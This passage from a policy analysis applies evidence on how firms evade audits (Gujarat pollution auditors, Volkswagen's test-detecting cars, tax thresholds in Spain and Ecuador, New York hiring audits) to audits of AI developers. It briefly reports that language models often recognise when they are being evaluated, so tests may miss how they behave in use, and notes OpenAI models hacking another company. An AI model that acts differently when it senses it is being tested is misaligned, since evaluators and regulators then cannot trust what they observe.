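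The results don't seem to come from better auditors choosing to work under the new rules. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, including 15 in the second year, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules. Comparing these firms' readings with the back-checks suggests the same thing, but less conclusively, because far fewer readings could be compared.

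The plants also polluted less, by 0.211 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reduction, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits the regulator's penalties, which gave slightly dirty plants little reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

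The reporting figures match those in a draft from a year earlier, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), but the pollution figures differ.

| Measure | 2012 draft | 2013 article |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor bias, control group (standard deviations) | −0.304 | −0.304 |
| Change in bias under the new rules | +0.210 | +0.210 |
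| False compliance, control group (percentage points) | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Change in false compliance under the new rules | −23.4 | −23.4 |
| Change in pollution (standard deviations) | −0.165 | −0.211 |
| Change in water pollution only | −0.223 | −0.300 |
| Change in air pollution only | −0.053 | −0.053 |

The researchers did not explain the revision. Both versions use 1,439 readings and report the same air results and the same share of readings within the limit. The revision therefore seems to have changed the size of some water readings, or how the researchers scaled them, without moving readings across the legal limit. Treating extreme values differently would have this effect. A few control plants had very high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.114. They argued against capping because those plants had long records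 of violations. Every version shows a fall in pollution, but the size of that fall is much less certain than the change in reporting.

The draft also claimed that the new rules had essentially eliminated the auditors' bias. The article's figure of nearly 70% is safer to quote, because auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% in that range.

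### Why lenient auditors got the work

Auditor shopping means looking for an auditor who will write a favorable report. It gives auditors a reason to become known for leniency, because strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones. It also rewards auditors who skip the measurements, since measuring wastes money if the client and the auditor have already agreed on the figures.

The 2012 draft contains a simple model of this market. A plant that wants a false clean report must pay the auditor an extra

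**qV − L**

on top of the price of an honest one. Here *q* is the chance that the regulator learns the truth, *V* is the future business that a lenient auditor would lose if the regulator banned it, and *L* is the extra business that a reputation for leniency brings. Suppose *V* is 100,000 rupees and *L* is 20,000 (these figures are invented). If *q* is 2%, the extra payment is 2,000 − 20,000, or minus 18,000. The auditor will lie at a discount, because lying is good for business.

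Suppose the plant could clean up for 25,000 rupees and would be fined 30,000 if an honest report showed its pollution. Cleaning up becomes the cheapest choice only when *q* exceeds 45%, and few regulators could check that often. Under random assignment and flat pay, the plant can no longer openly reward a good report, so the auditor only compares *qV* with *L* and reports honestly once *q* exceeds 20%. Random assignment should also reduce *L*, because leniency no longer wins clients, so the *q* needed for honest reporting would be even lower.

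The model helps explain why Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together. Back-checks alone are a weak deterrent if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired. Central payment doesn't stop a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor if the plant still makes the choice. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and if nobody checks the work, an auditor paid a higher fee can keep the difference or pass it back to the client. With all the changes in place, a plant could still offer a bribe, but only to an auditor it had not chosen and whose work someone might repeat within days.

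In the draft, Duflo and colleagues also found that auditors lied most about the pollutants for which the regulator most often cited plants. When a pollutant's share of citations was one percentage point higher, false compliance was 0.8 points higher in the control group and 0.6 points higher under the new rules. They took this as a sign that auditors were protecting their clients as well as saving effort. If auditors had only been saving effort, they would have faked air readings most, because these cost the most to take.

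This evidence is weaker than the main results. It covers only a few pollutants, and the published article leaves it out of the main text. The comparison of water and air is also mixed. Auditors understated water pollution by more on average, but falsely reported compliance slightly more often for air. Laziness clearly explains part of the misreporting, because auditors reported some very clean chimneys as barely compliant, which didn't help the client. Still, the pattern is a plausible warning for AI, where a developer's auditor would have most reason to be lenient about a breach of the developer's own safety framework, because that finding is the most likely to lead to a fine.

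### How far the evidence carries to AI

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed or what would happen if a legislature adopted only one. There is some suggestive evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by 0.257 standard deviations, relative to the control group, when accuracy pay began. But that comparison was not randomized, and in the draft the result of a similar analysis, of the share of readings reported as compliant, moved in the wrong direction by 7.3 points. The researchers attributed this to their method of adjusting for trends over time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after a recent back-check at one of their clients.

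The experiment lasted two years in one state, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat's regulator also had the power to impose serious penalties. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits had their utilities cut off at least once. The American AI laws threaten developers with far weaker penalties, so more honest audits might change developers' conduct less than they changed the plants'.

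An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, but two competent, honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer kept its promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Developers' claims about their safeguards are often vague, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from a large group that includes staff of several AI auditing organizations. Paying auditors to agree with a second opinion could make matters worse, because they might report whatever they expect the other auditor to think.

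Some parts of an AI audit, however, can be rechecked much like a pollution reading. A back-checker could rerun a test of dangerous capabilities on a stored copy of the model, or check the date of a promised test. This may be easier than rechecking wastewater, which can change between visits. The tested design therefore seems usable for facts and test results, but much less so for the auditor's opinion on whether the safeguards are good enough.

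The small size of the market is a more practical obstacle. In the first year of the study, Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people outside the companies work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. Many of their organizations specialize, such as Apollo Research in deception by models and SecureBio in biological risks. If only three organizations can assess a particular risk, random assignment stops a developer from choosing among them, but the developer could still win favor with all three by hiring them for other work.

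An auditor with few clients depends more on each one. An audit team in Gujarat with a full load of 15 plants lost a fifteenth of its work when one plant left, while an AI auditor with four clients would lose a quarter. The AI auditor might also lose access to unreleased models, a risk that Brundage and colleagues say puts pressure on today's assessors to avoid unwelcome findings. Back-checking is also harder in AI because the second auditor is likely to be a competitor or former colleague of the first. Gujarat avoided part of this problem by using colleges that never audited the plants in the study. Government bodies could do the back-checks for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has more than 100 technical staff.

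Credit rating is a closer match to AI auditing in these respects, since a few large agencies sell opinions to the companies they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. The study was observational, but it suggests that the conflict of interest extends to expert opinions and to markets with few sellers. Large auditors have more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues thought recent American experience showed that reputation was not enough without regulatory oversight.

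### Independence rules in Illinois and California

The old Gujarat audit system is an uncomfortable precedent for the American laws. It had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client, and a ban for those that filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as developers will in Illinois, and the regulator rarely checked the auditors' work.

California's independence rules mostly address personal and business ties, which are a real danger but one the Gujarat experiment did not test. An auditor with no such ties can still want the company to hire it again next year. Brundage and colleagues would also restrict job changes more than California does, with a cooling-off period for people moving from developers to auditors or the reverse.

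SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, for which California will consider whether the auditor's fee is at market rates and does not depend on the result. The design tested in Gujarat also used a fee that didn't depend on the result, but not a market rate. The market rate there was well below the cost of an honest audit, and the researchers had to pay almost twice as much. A market-rate rule can expose a suspiciously high fee, but it will not catch a cheap audit if every auditor sells cheap audits. The state could close this gap by asking, in its detailed criteria, for evidence that the fee covers the cost of the work.

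After the experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013) recommended that Gujarat's regulator assign auditors randomly each year, hire outside experts to back-check them, and fix the structure of their pay. The American independence rules include none of these measures. The nearest proposal for AI comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want policymakers to set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would work like a back-check only if it repeated some of the auditors' tests instead of just reading their paperwork.

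### Other ways to pay for an audit

Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when the audited firm pays its auditor. In an appendix, they list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on which would work best for AI. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

Insurers could pay for audits of the developers they cover. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate findings. But an insurer whose policy covers losses up to $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that wanted a developer's business might choose a lenient auditor.

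A **pool run by the regulator** comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would pay the auditors from it. The regulator would also have to assign the auditors, because developers that chose their own could still shop for lenient ones. The pool would need steady funding, and the regulator would need enough expertise to recognize a qualified auditor.

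An **industry levy** could raise the money without relying on a yearly public budget. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would bring in $500,000 a year from a developer at the Illinois revenue threshold, and more from larger ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an industry body or an independent entity could administer the levy. An industry body would be riskier, because the audited companies could then influence the auditors together instead of one at a time.

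Business customers in sensitive or regulated sectors might also pay for audits. A hospital has good reason to want to know whether a model gives false medical information, but much less reason to pay for an investigation of whether the developer's internal models evade monitoring. Each customer would also prefer that another one paid.

Brundage and colleagues also mention hybrids. In one version, a levy might fund a basic audit by an assigned auditor, while insurers or customers pay for extra work on the risks that concern them. This would protect the basic audit from the developer's influence without requiring the regulator to fund every question someone wants answered.

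### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have serious reasons to want to choose their own auditors. They know their systems and may be better than a regulator at finding a suitable specialist. A randomly assigned auditor might be excellent at testing for cyberattacks but know little about biology. Changing auditors every year would also waste much of what the last one had learned, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledge for financial audits of complex companies. They suggest longer assignments, and the 2012 draft gives five years as an example. The auditor would then have time to learn the business without depending on the client to renew the contract.

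A regulator could address the problem of expertise in a similar way, by listing the auditors qualified for each kind of risk and assigning one at random from the relevant list. The developer could object to an auditor that worked for a competitor or lacked a necessary skill, but would have to give reasons. If it had an unlimited right to object, it could again shop for a lenient auditor by rejecting every strict one.

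Another argument is that choice rewards good auditors, and even Gujarat offers some support for this. According to the draft, an auditor in the control group whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher could charge 14,630 rupees more, a large premium when the average price was about 24,000. Some plants evidently valued an honest audit. But enough others preferred a dishonest one that false compliance remained widespread, and those are the plants on which a regulator most needs honest reports.

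Taking away the choice of auditor could also lead firms to avoid audits. In the experiment, about 70% of plants under the new rules filed an audit each year, compared with 74% of control plants in the first year and 64% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, so losing the choice did not noticeably reduce filing. Those audits were mandatory, whereas under California's voluntary system a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could lawfully go without an audit. Random assignment therefore fits Illinois better.

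The hardest objection to back-checks is confidentiality. A developer that has to show its secrets to an auditor will want to know who will see them, and a back-check adds a second group of outsiders. The regulator could vet auditors before listing them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Back-checkers could work under the same conditions, using the same copies and test equipment as the first auditor. More people would still learn the developer's secrets, but none of the material would have to leave its premises.

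## How do firms escape or satisfy a check without meeting its purpose?

Even an auditor that the developer neither chose nor pays may learn little. The developer might stay outside the rule that requires the audit, just as companies in the United States and Spain have stayed below size thresholds. It might show the auditor a model that behaves better than the one customers use, as Volkswagen did with cars that ran cleanly only in the laboratory. Or it might correct a figure that the auditor can verify and shift the error to one that nobody checks, as firms in Ecuador did when they admitted to more sales but claimed higher costs.

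### Staying small to avoid an audit

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, and its outside auditor to report on that assessment. Much of the cost is fixed, so the burden is greatest for small firms, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016). RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that among companies with a market value of up to $75 million, the median audit fee in 2004 was 1.14% of revenue for those that filed a report on internal controls and 0.79% for those that did not. Among companies worth more than $1 billion, the figures were 0.13% and 0.07%.

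The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed Section 404 for companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, controlling shareholders and other affiliates. Only the float on the last business day of the second fiscal quarter counted. A company that reached the threshold could not easily return to the postponed group. Until December 2005, it had to bring both its revenue and its float below $25 million for two consecutive years.

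Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some exempt companies deliberately stayed below the exemption threshold. Their 2008 draft of the same title compared exempt companies with similar ones that had already crossed the threshold and had little chance of falling back below it. It then checked whether the difference between the two groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the law existed. It sorted companies from those earlier years by the rule the SEC later adopted. The sample had 6,946 yearly observations of companies worth $150 million or less.

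After the postponement, exempt companies were 8.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison predicted to be below $75 million a year later. Of all companies in the sample, 77% were below that amount. The draft also estimates how the exempt companies managed this.

| Action by exempt companies | Estimated change | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Investing less (float of $45 million or more) | 3.3% of total assets, relative to smaller exempt companies | Almost no change in investment |
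| Buying another company | 2.2 points less likely | 9.8% |
| Paying cash to shareholders | 1.9 points more likely; a further 3.2 points if float was $45 million or more | 9.8% |
| Announcing bad news in the quarter before the test date | Bad news rose by 28.9 points as a share of good and bad news | 22.2% |
| Reporting higher earnings than a year before, in the same quarter | 5.4 points less likely | 50.6% |
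| Selling new shares | No clear change | Not applicable |

Paying out cash lowers the share price because the company then has less cash. Bad news and weak earnings can lower the price briefly, which was enough when only one day's price counted. Earnings also rose unusually fast in the following quarter, which suggests that managers had shifted some profit into it.

Some of these estimates are fragile. The results for acquisitions and earnings were only marginally significant, and the result for bad news came from 175 company-quarters, which the researchers classified by reading headlines. Companies already over the line may also have differed from exempt ones in ways that changed after 2002. But the companies nearest the line cut investment the most, as one would expect if the line caused the cuts.

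Most of this was avoidance, since a company may lawfully invest less or pay a dividend, but it meant that the companies never undertook some projects. Shifting profit between quarters is closer to misreporting, and Section 404 was meant to make those same accounts more reliable.

### Reporting less to avoid the tax inspectors

Spanish firms responded to a revenue threshold with something closer to evasion. Since 1995 a special unit of Spain's tax agency has monitored firms with more than €6 million in annual operating revenue. The unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the agency, and they are better qualified. Firms above and below the threshold face the same tax rates, paperwork and automatic checks of their returns against other records, so a firm that reports €5.9 million gains mainly by attracting less scrutiny.

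Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms clustered just below the €6 million revenue line. The details come from their 2015 working paper of the same title, which uses the accounts of roughly 80% of Spanish firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. The researchers counted the firms at each level of revenue and drew a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out those around €6 million, to estimate how many firms would have reported each amount if the line had not existed. More firms than estimated reported revenue just below the line, and fewer reported revenue just above it.

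Firms near the line reported an average of €94,000 (about 1.6%) less revenue than they otherwise would have. That average includes firms that did nothing. The roughly 250 firms a year that reacted cut their reported revenue by somewhere between €276,000 and €520,000.

A firm can cut its reported revenue by selling less or by hiding sales, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked for signs of each in firms' reported spending. Firms just below the revenue threshold reported spending almost 80% of their revenue on materials and 10% on wages, compared with 78% and 11% for firms just above it. If productive firms had only held back their output, both shares should have been lower just below the threshold. The higher share for materials instead fits firms that hid sales and exaggerated their purchases, and the lower share for wages fits firms that paid some staff off the books. The researchers caution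 that these patterns do not prove what caused them, because firms partly chose which side of the threshold to be on.

The reaction also depended on who a firm's customers were. Average cuts were between €110,000 and €150,000 in sectors such as metal manufacturing, which sell mostly to other businesses, but only €60,000 to €70,000 in retail and in restaurants and hotels. Business customers record their purchases to claim them against tax, so an inspector can compare their books with the seller's, but diners seldom keep their receipts. Extra inspectors were therefore a greater threat to manufacturers, which made more effort to avoid them.

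Firms that could not avoid the unit seem to have reported more truthfully. Firms above the €6 million threshold reported taxable profits of about 6% of revenue, compared with 5% for firms below it. The gap persisted well away from the threshold, where few firms could have been adjusting their figures to stay under it. A heavier check can therefore improve the reports of the firms it covers while leading firms near its threshold to lie about their size.

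### Would AI developers do the same?

The $500 million revenue threshold in the American AI laws should matter little to the biggest developers. A company with $5 billion in revenue would have to give up nine-tenths of its business to fall below it, which would cost far more than the duties it avoided.

For a company expecting $505 million in revenue, the choice is closer. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, turning away $5 million of business costs it $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation in California. Delaying a contract from December to January would cost even less, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A growing company would usually gain only one more year outside the rules. Hiding sales, as the Spanish firms apparently did, is probably less attractive to a developer whose investors want to see revenue grow.

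The compute threshold, at 10^26 operations, is easier to exploit. A firm can stay below it by training a smaller model, but that model will probably be less capable. Counting the operations differently has almost no drawback for the firm.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a short piece of text it learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore uses about 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold. If another model of the same size wrote 10 trillion of those tokens, generating them took about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10^25 in all. Including those operations brings the total to 1.09 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

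SB 53's computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the law does not specify whether producing training data counts. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, also consists largely of generating text, so a developer might argue about which category some of its computing belongs to. This is avoidance if the developer's reading of the law is reasonable, and evasion if the developer knows the reading is wrong and conceals the true total. New York City's hiring-audit law has a similar weakness because employers have discretion over whether it covers their software.

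A developer that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer even if its next model falls below it. But a transparency report is required only for new frontier models, so the developer could release the smaller model without a report.

The Spanish findings suggest that closer monitoring would work best on developers that rent their computing power. A cloud company keeps its own bills and usage logs, which an inspector could compare with the total the developer reports. A developer with its own data centers holds most of the records itself. Regulators are also unlikely to detect avoidance by looking for a cluster of models just below the threshold, as Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez did with firms, because that method needs thousands of firms and there are far too few models of this size.

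### Cars that recognized the test

Volkswagen submitted its diesel cars to the required emissions test, and they passed because their software detected when they were being tested.

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that it meets limits on pollutants, including nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and damage the lungs. The test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds and times. According to an EPA notice of violation dated September 18, 2015, Volkswagen's software recognized the test by tracking the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but made them less effective on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times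 the permitted level. The notice covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

Even an honest tester repeating the official test would not have exposed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by fitting measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned the work.

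Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California's Air Resources Board tested the updated cars and found little improvement. According to the EPA's notice, the company admitted what it had done only after the EPA and the California board made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The Justice Department later said that employees had also used software updates to make cars better at recognizing a test, while telling regulators that the updates were improvements.

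In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. These sums are thousands of times larger than the maximum fine for a first violation under the American AI laws. The prospect of heavy penalties had not deterred the company for years, presumably because the routine test was so unlikely to catch it.

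### Showing evaluators a different model

An AI developer can create a similar gap between the test and ordinary use. It can give evaluators a different version from the one customers get, or use different settings, such as safety filters that are on during the test but off for some customers. It can also run a test many times and publish only the result it likes.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score, which earned second place, came from an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version that the public could download. When the site later tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but the site's operators said that it should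 have been clearer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the same website before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some developers choose which variants' scores to publish. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Even so, selecting the best of many scores tends to overstate performance. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the variant's true level, so a developer can report it accurately and still mislead readers.

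A developer worried about regulation has reason to want a low score on a test of whether its model can help someone build a weapon. It could get one by giving the model fewer tools, less time or fewer attempts than a determined user would. If it ran several versions of the test and published only the lowest score, it might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but an outsider would have to learn that the other scores exist before challenging the omission.

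A language model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models distinguished tests from real use much better than chance, though less well than people did. An evaluator might therefore see behavior that differs from real use even if the developer hands over exactly the model it sells, with the same settings. Continuous monitoring of the model in use would be harder to fool this way.

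### Moving the misstatement

A firm can also answer a check accurately and leave its overall report almost as false as before. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax agency emailed almost 8,000 firms that had reported less revenue than records from customers, credit card companies, banks and customs showed they had received. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied how the firms replied. The emails concerned sales from earlier years, so the firms could change only what they reported.

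Most firms did not reply to the emailed notices. Between 11% and 19% filed an amended return, depending on the year. Some emails never arrived, and under Ecuadorian law the agency could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if it had delivered the notice by hand.

The firms that did raise their reported revenue seem to have admitted little beyond what the agency already knew. For two of the three tax years, the agency's email gave the revenue it had calculated. More than a third of the firms that then amended their returns reported exactly that amount, and those that raised their revenue added an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between the agency's figure and their original one. For the other year, the agency told firms only that a gap existed, and those that raised their revenue added an average of 36 cents per dollar.

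They also reported 96 cents more in costs for each extra dollar of revenue. Because the tax falls on profit, the added costs offset almost all of the added revenue. The agency's sample letter concerned a firm that had declared $190,500 when other records showed $255,300, a gap of $64,800. At the average rates, such a firm would report about $60,100 more revenue and $57,700 more costs, raising its taxable profit by only $2,400. Ecuadorian firms first had to share 15% of profit with their employees and then paid 25% tax on the rest, so the government would collect about $510 in additional tax.

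Some of the new costs may have been real costs that firms had not claimed before. Carrillo and colleagues point out that a firm may understate both sales and costs, because a small firm with a normal profit rate attracts less attention than a large firm with a low one. But the pattern does not look like firms correcting honest mistakes. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue, and costs rose almost as much as revenue even when the gap ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The category that firms raised most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard for outsiders to verify.

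The study had no randomly chosen control group. It assumes that the firms would not have amended their returns without the agency's emails. That seems safe, since hardly any firms amended old returns before the emails went out, and those that received no email continued to leave theirs alone.

An AI developer's report also mixes facts that outsiders can verify with judgments that they can't. Suppose a regulator uses a cloud company's logs to show that a developer failed to report ten incidents. The developer might add all ten to its report but describe each as minor. If an inspector proves that a training run used more computing than declared, the developer might accept the higher total but attribute the difference to experiments that it says don't count.

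The damage may be smaller in incident reporting than in tax. Firms can cancel out extra reported revenue by reporting extra costs, but a regulator that receives a mild description of an incident still knows it happened and can investigate. The regulator also needs some way to examine how severe the incident was. Carrillo and colleagues conclude something similar about tax in a policy brief on their study: outside records could become more useful as they cover more transactions and as tax agencies get better at checking everything else.

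### Burden or stakes?

Firms may resist a check because it takes money and time, or because they stand to lose something if the truth comes out. Making the check cheaper should help in the first case but not in the second. (Liability for findings depends on what a firm has to hide, so it belongs with the stakes here.)

The clearest attempt to separate the effect of a tax from the effect of its paperwork comes from Finland, where businesses with less than €8,500 in annual sales did not have to register for value-added tax. *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms* (Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen, 2016) found that many businesses stayed just below that threshold. In 2004 the government phased the tax in more gently. A business with €10,000 in sales and no deductible expenses then owed €250 instead of €2,200, yet the clustering did not change. In 2010 the government let small businesses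 report once a year instead of every month and made the tax relief easier to claim, and the clustering fell sharply. *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, a summary by VATT, the Finnish research institute behind the study, also attributes the fall to the lighter paperwork.

The burden clearly mattered there, but these were tiny businesses, nearly all with a single owner. Harju and colleagues estimate that reporting cost about €1,600 a year, or 19% of sales at the threshold. The same share of $500 million would be about $94 million, far more than the AI laws seem likely to cost anyone in paperwork and audit fees.

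Burden is also the most likely explanation for the American companies that stayed below $75 million. Section 404 was expensive for small firms, and Gao and colleagues found no evidence that managers were trying to protect private benefits that better controls might have threatened. Some may still have feared that an audit would reveal weak controls, but the study did not measure this directly.

In Spain the stakes seem to have mattered more. Tax rates and paperwork were the same on both sides of the €6 million line, and the odd figures for materials and wages suggest that many firms had something to hide. The burden may also have contributed, since dealing with inspectors takes time. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez noticed a smaller cluster at about €4.75 million, where firms became subject to an outside audit of their accounts. Audit fees could explain that cluster, but it is hard to interpret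 because the audit requirement also depended on other measures of size.

Volkswagen's fraud had almost nothing to do with the burden of testing. According to the Justice Department, its supervisors had concluded that they could not design a diesel engine that met American emissions limits and still attracted enough customers. A less burdensome test would not have helped them design one.

The Ecuadorian firms could amend their returns online without sending any documents, so the burden of replying was small. Even that small burden might have deterred a firm that did not expect the agency to pursue it. For firms that did reply, the obvious reason to add costs to their returns was to keep the tax bill down.

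Large AI developers are more like Volkswagen than like a Finnish sole trader. Simpler forms and cheaper audits might stop a company with $490 million in revenue from holding back its growth, but they would probably do little to make a much larger company reveal that its new model had failed a safety test.

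## What have firms done under the AI audit and disclosure laws so far?

Evidence about how firms respond to the AI laws themselves is still limited. The longest record comes from New York City, which has required employers to audit some of their hiring software since July 2023. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. By August, a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI's models had also hacked another company, but the state says OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

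### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. The law sets no limit on how biased the software may be. Its supporters hoped job seekers would avoid employers with bad results, leading employers to choose fairer tools.

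*Null Compliance* (2024) is the main study of how employers responded. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. The researchers deliberately included employers they already knew had posted audits, so the posting rate among similar employers in general was probably lower.

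Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, so these numbers don't prove mass disobedience, even if they look like it. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring résumés. One needs an audit because it rejects everybody who scores below 70. The other gives the score a weight of 30% and an interview 40%, so it doesn't need one, but an applicant has no way to tell the two companies apart.

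The researchers listed seven possible reasons why they might find nothing on an employer's website. Only some of them would be violations.

| Why an employer might appear silent | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| It does not use such software | No |
| It uses the software but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its use |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its use | Only if it is wrong |
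| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Probably, if it goes on using the software |
| It had an audit done and chose not to post it | Yes, if the law covers its use |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where nobody can easily find them | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

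The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. It also makes a compliance rate impossible to calculate, because the students' results don't show how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers. If 30% did, about 117 needed an audit, and the 18 that posted one would make the compliance rate 15%. If only 5% did, about 20 needed an audit, and the rate would be 90%.

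Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. One employer said it used the software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City to comply. This is a fairly harmless form of avoidance, since the law hasn't failed if an employer gives up the software instead of auditing it. It is unclear whether applicants gained, because human recruiters can be biased too and no law makes employers publish the recruiters' results.

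### Audits that employers paid for and did not post

There is also some second-hand evidence of evasion. For a companion study, Groves and colleagues interviewed people who carry out these audits. Several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

The audit's results are a more likely explanation for this than cost, since the client had already paid the auditor and putting a document on a website costs almost nothing. American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a hiring method deserves a closer look if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. If a program passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid such a result, but it requires the employer to publish the exact figure that a lawyer would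 need to start a discrimination case.

The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that took down its audit before the students began their search. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have taken the audit down because it had stopped using the software in the city, but it did not reply to the researchers.

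The researchers caution that this pattern doesn't prove that employers hid bad results. Employers with fairer software may have been more willing to commission an audit, and some of the measurements may be wrong. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios, mostly for small indigenous groups. The city's rules allow employers to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

The penalties give an employer with a bad result some reason to stay quiet. The city can fine it up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 in a year for a single continuing violation. *Null Compliance* argues that a federal or private discrimination case could cost much more. The case it cites as an example ended in a settlement of $365,000, which is less than the city's maximum, so the argument depends on how likely each penalty is. Suppose that posting a bad audit raises the chance of such a settlement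 by 10 percentage points, at an expected cost of $36,500, and that an employer that stays silent has a 5% chance of paying the city's full fine, at an expected cost of about $27,400. Silence is cheaper. If the chance of the fine were 10%, posting would be cheaper. (The two chances are invented.)

Liability is the only one of the five parts of the verification burden that has some evidence behind it in New York. That evidence is what auditors recall about their clients, and no employer has said that it withheld an audit because of liability.

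### How closely the city looked

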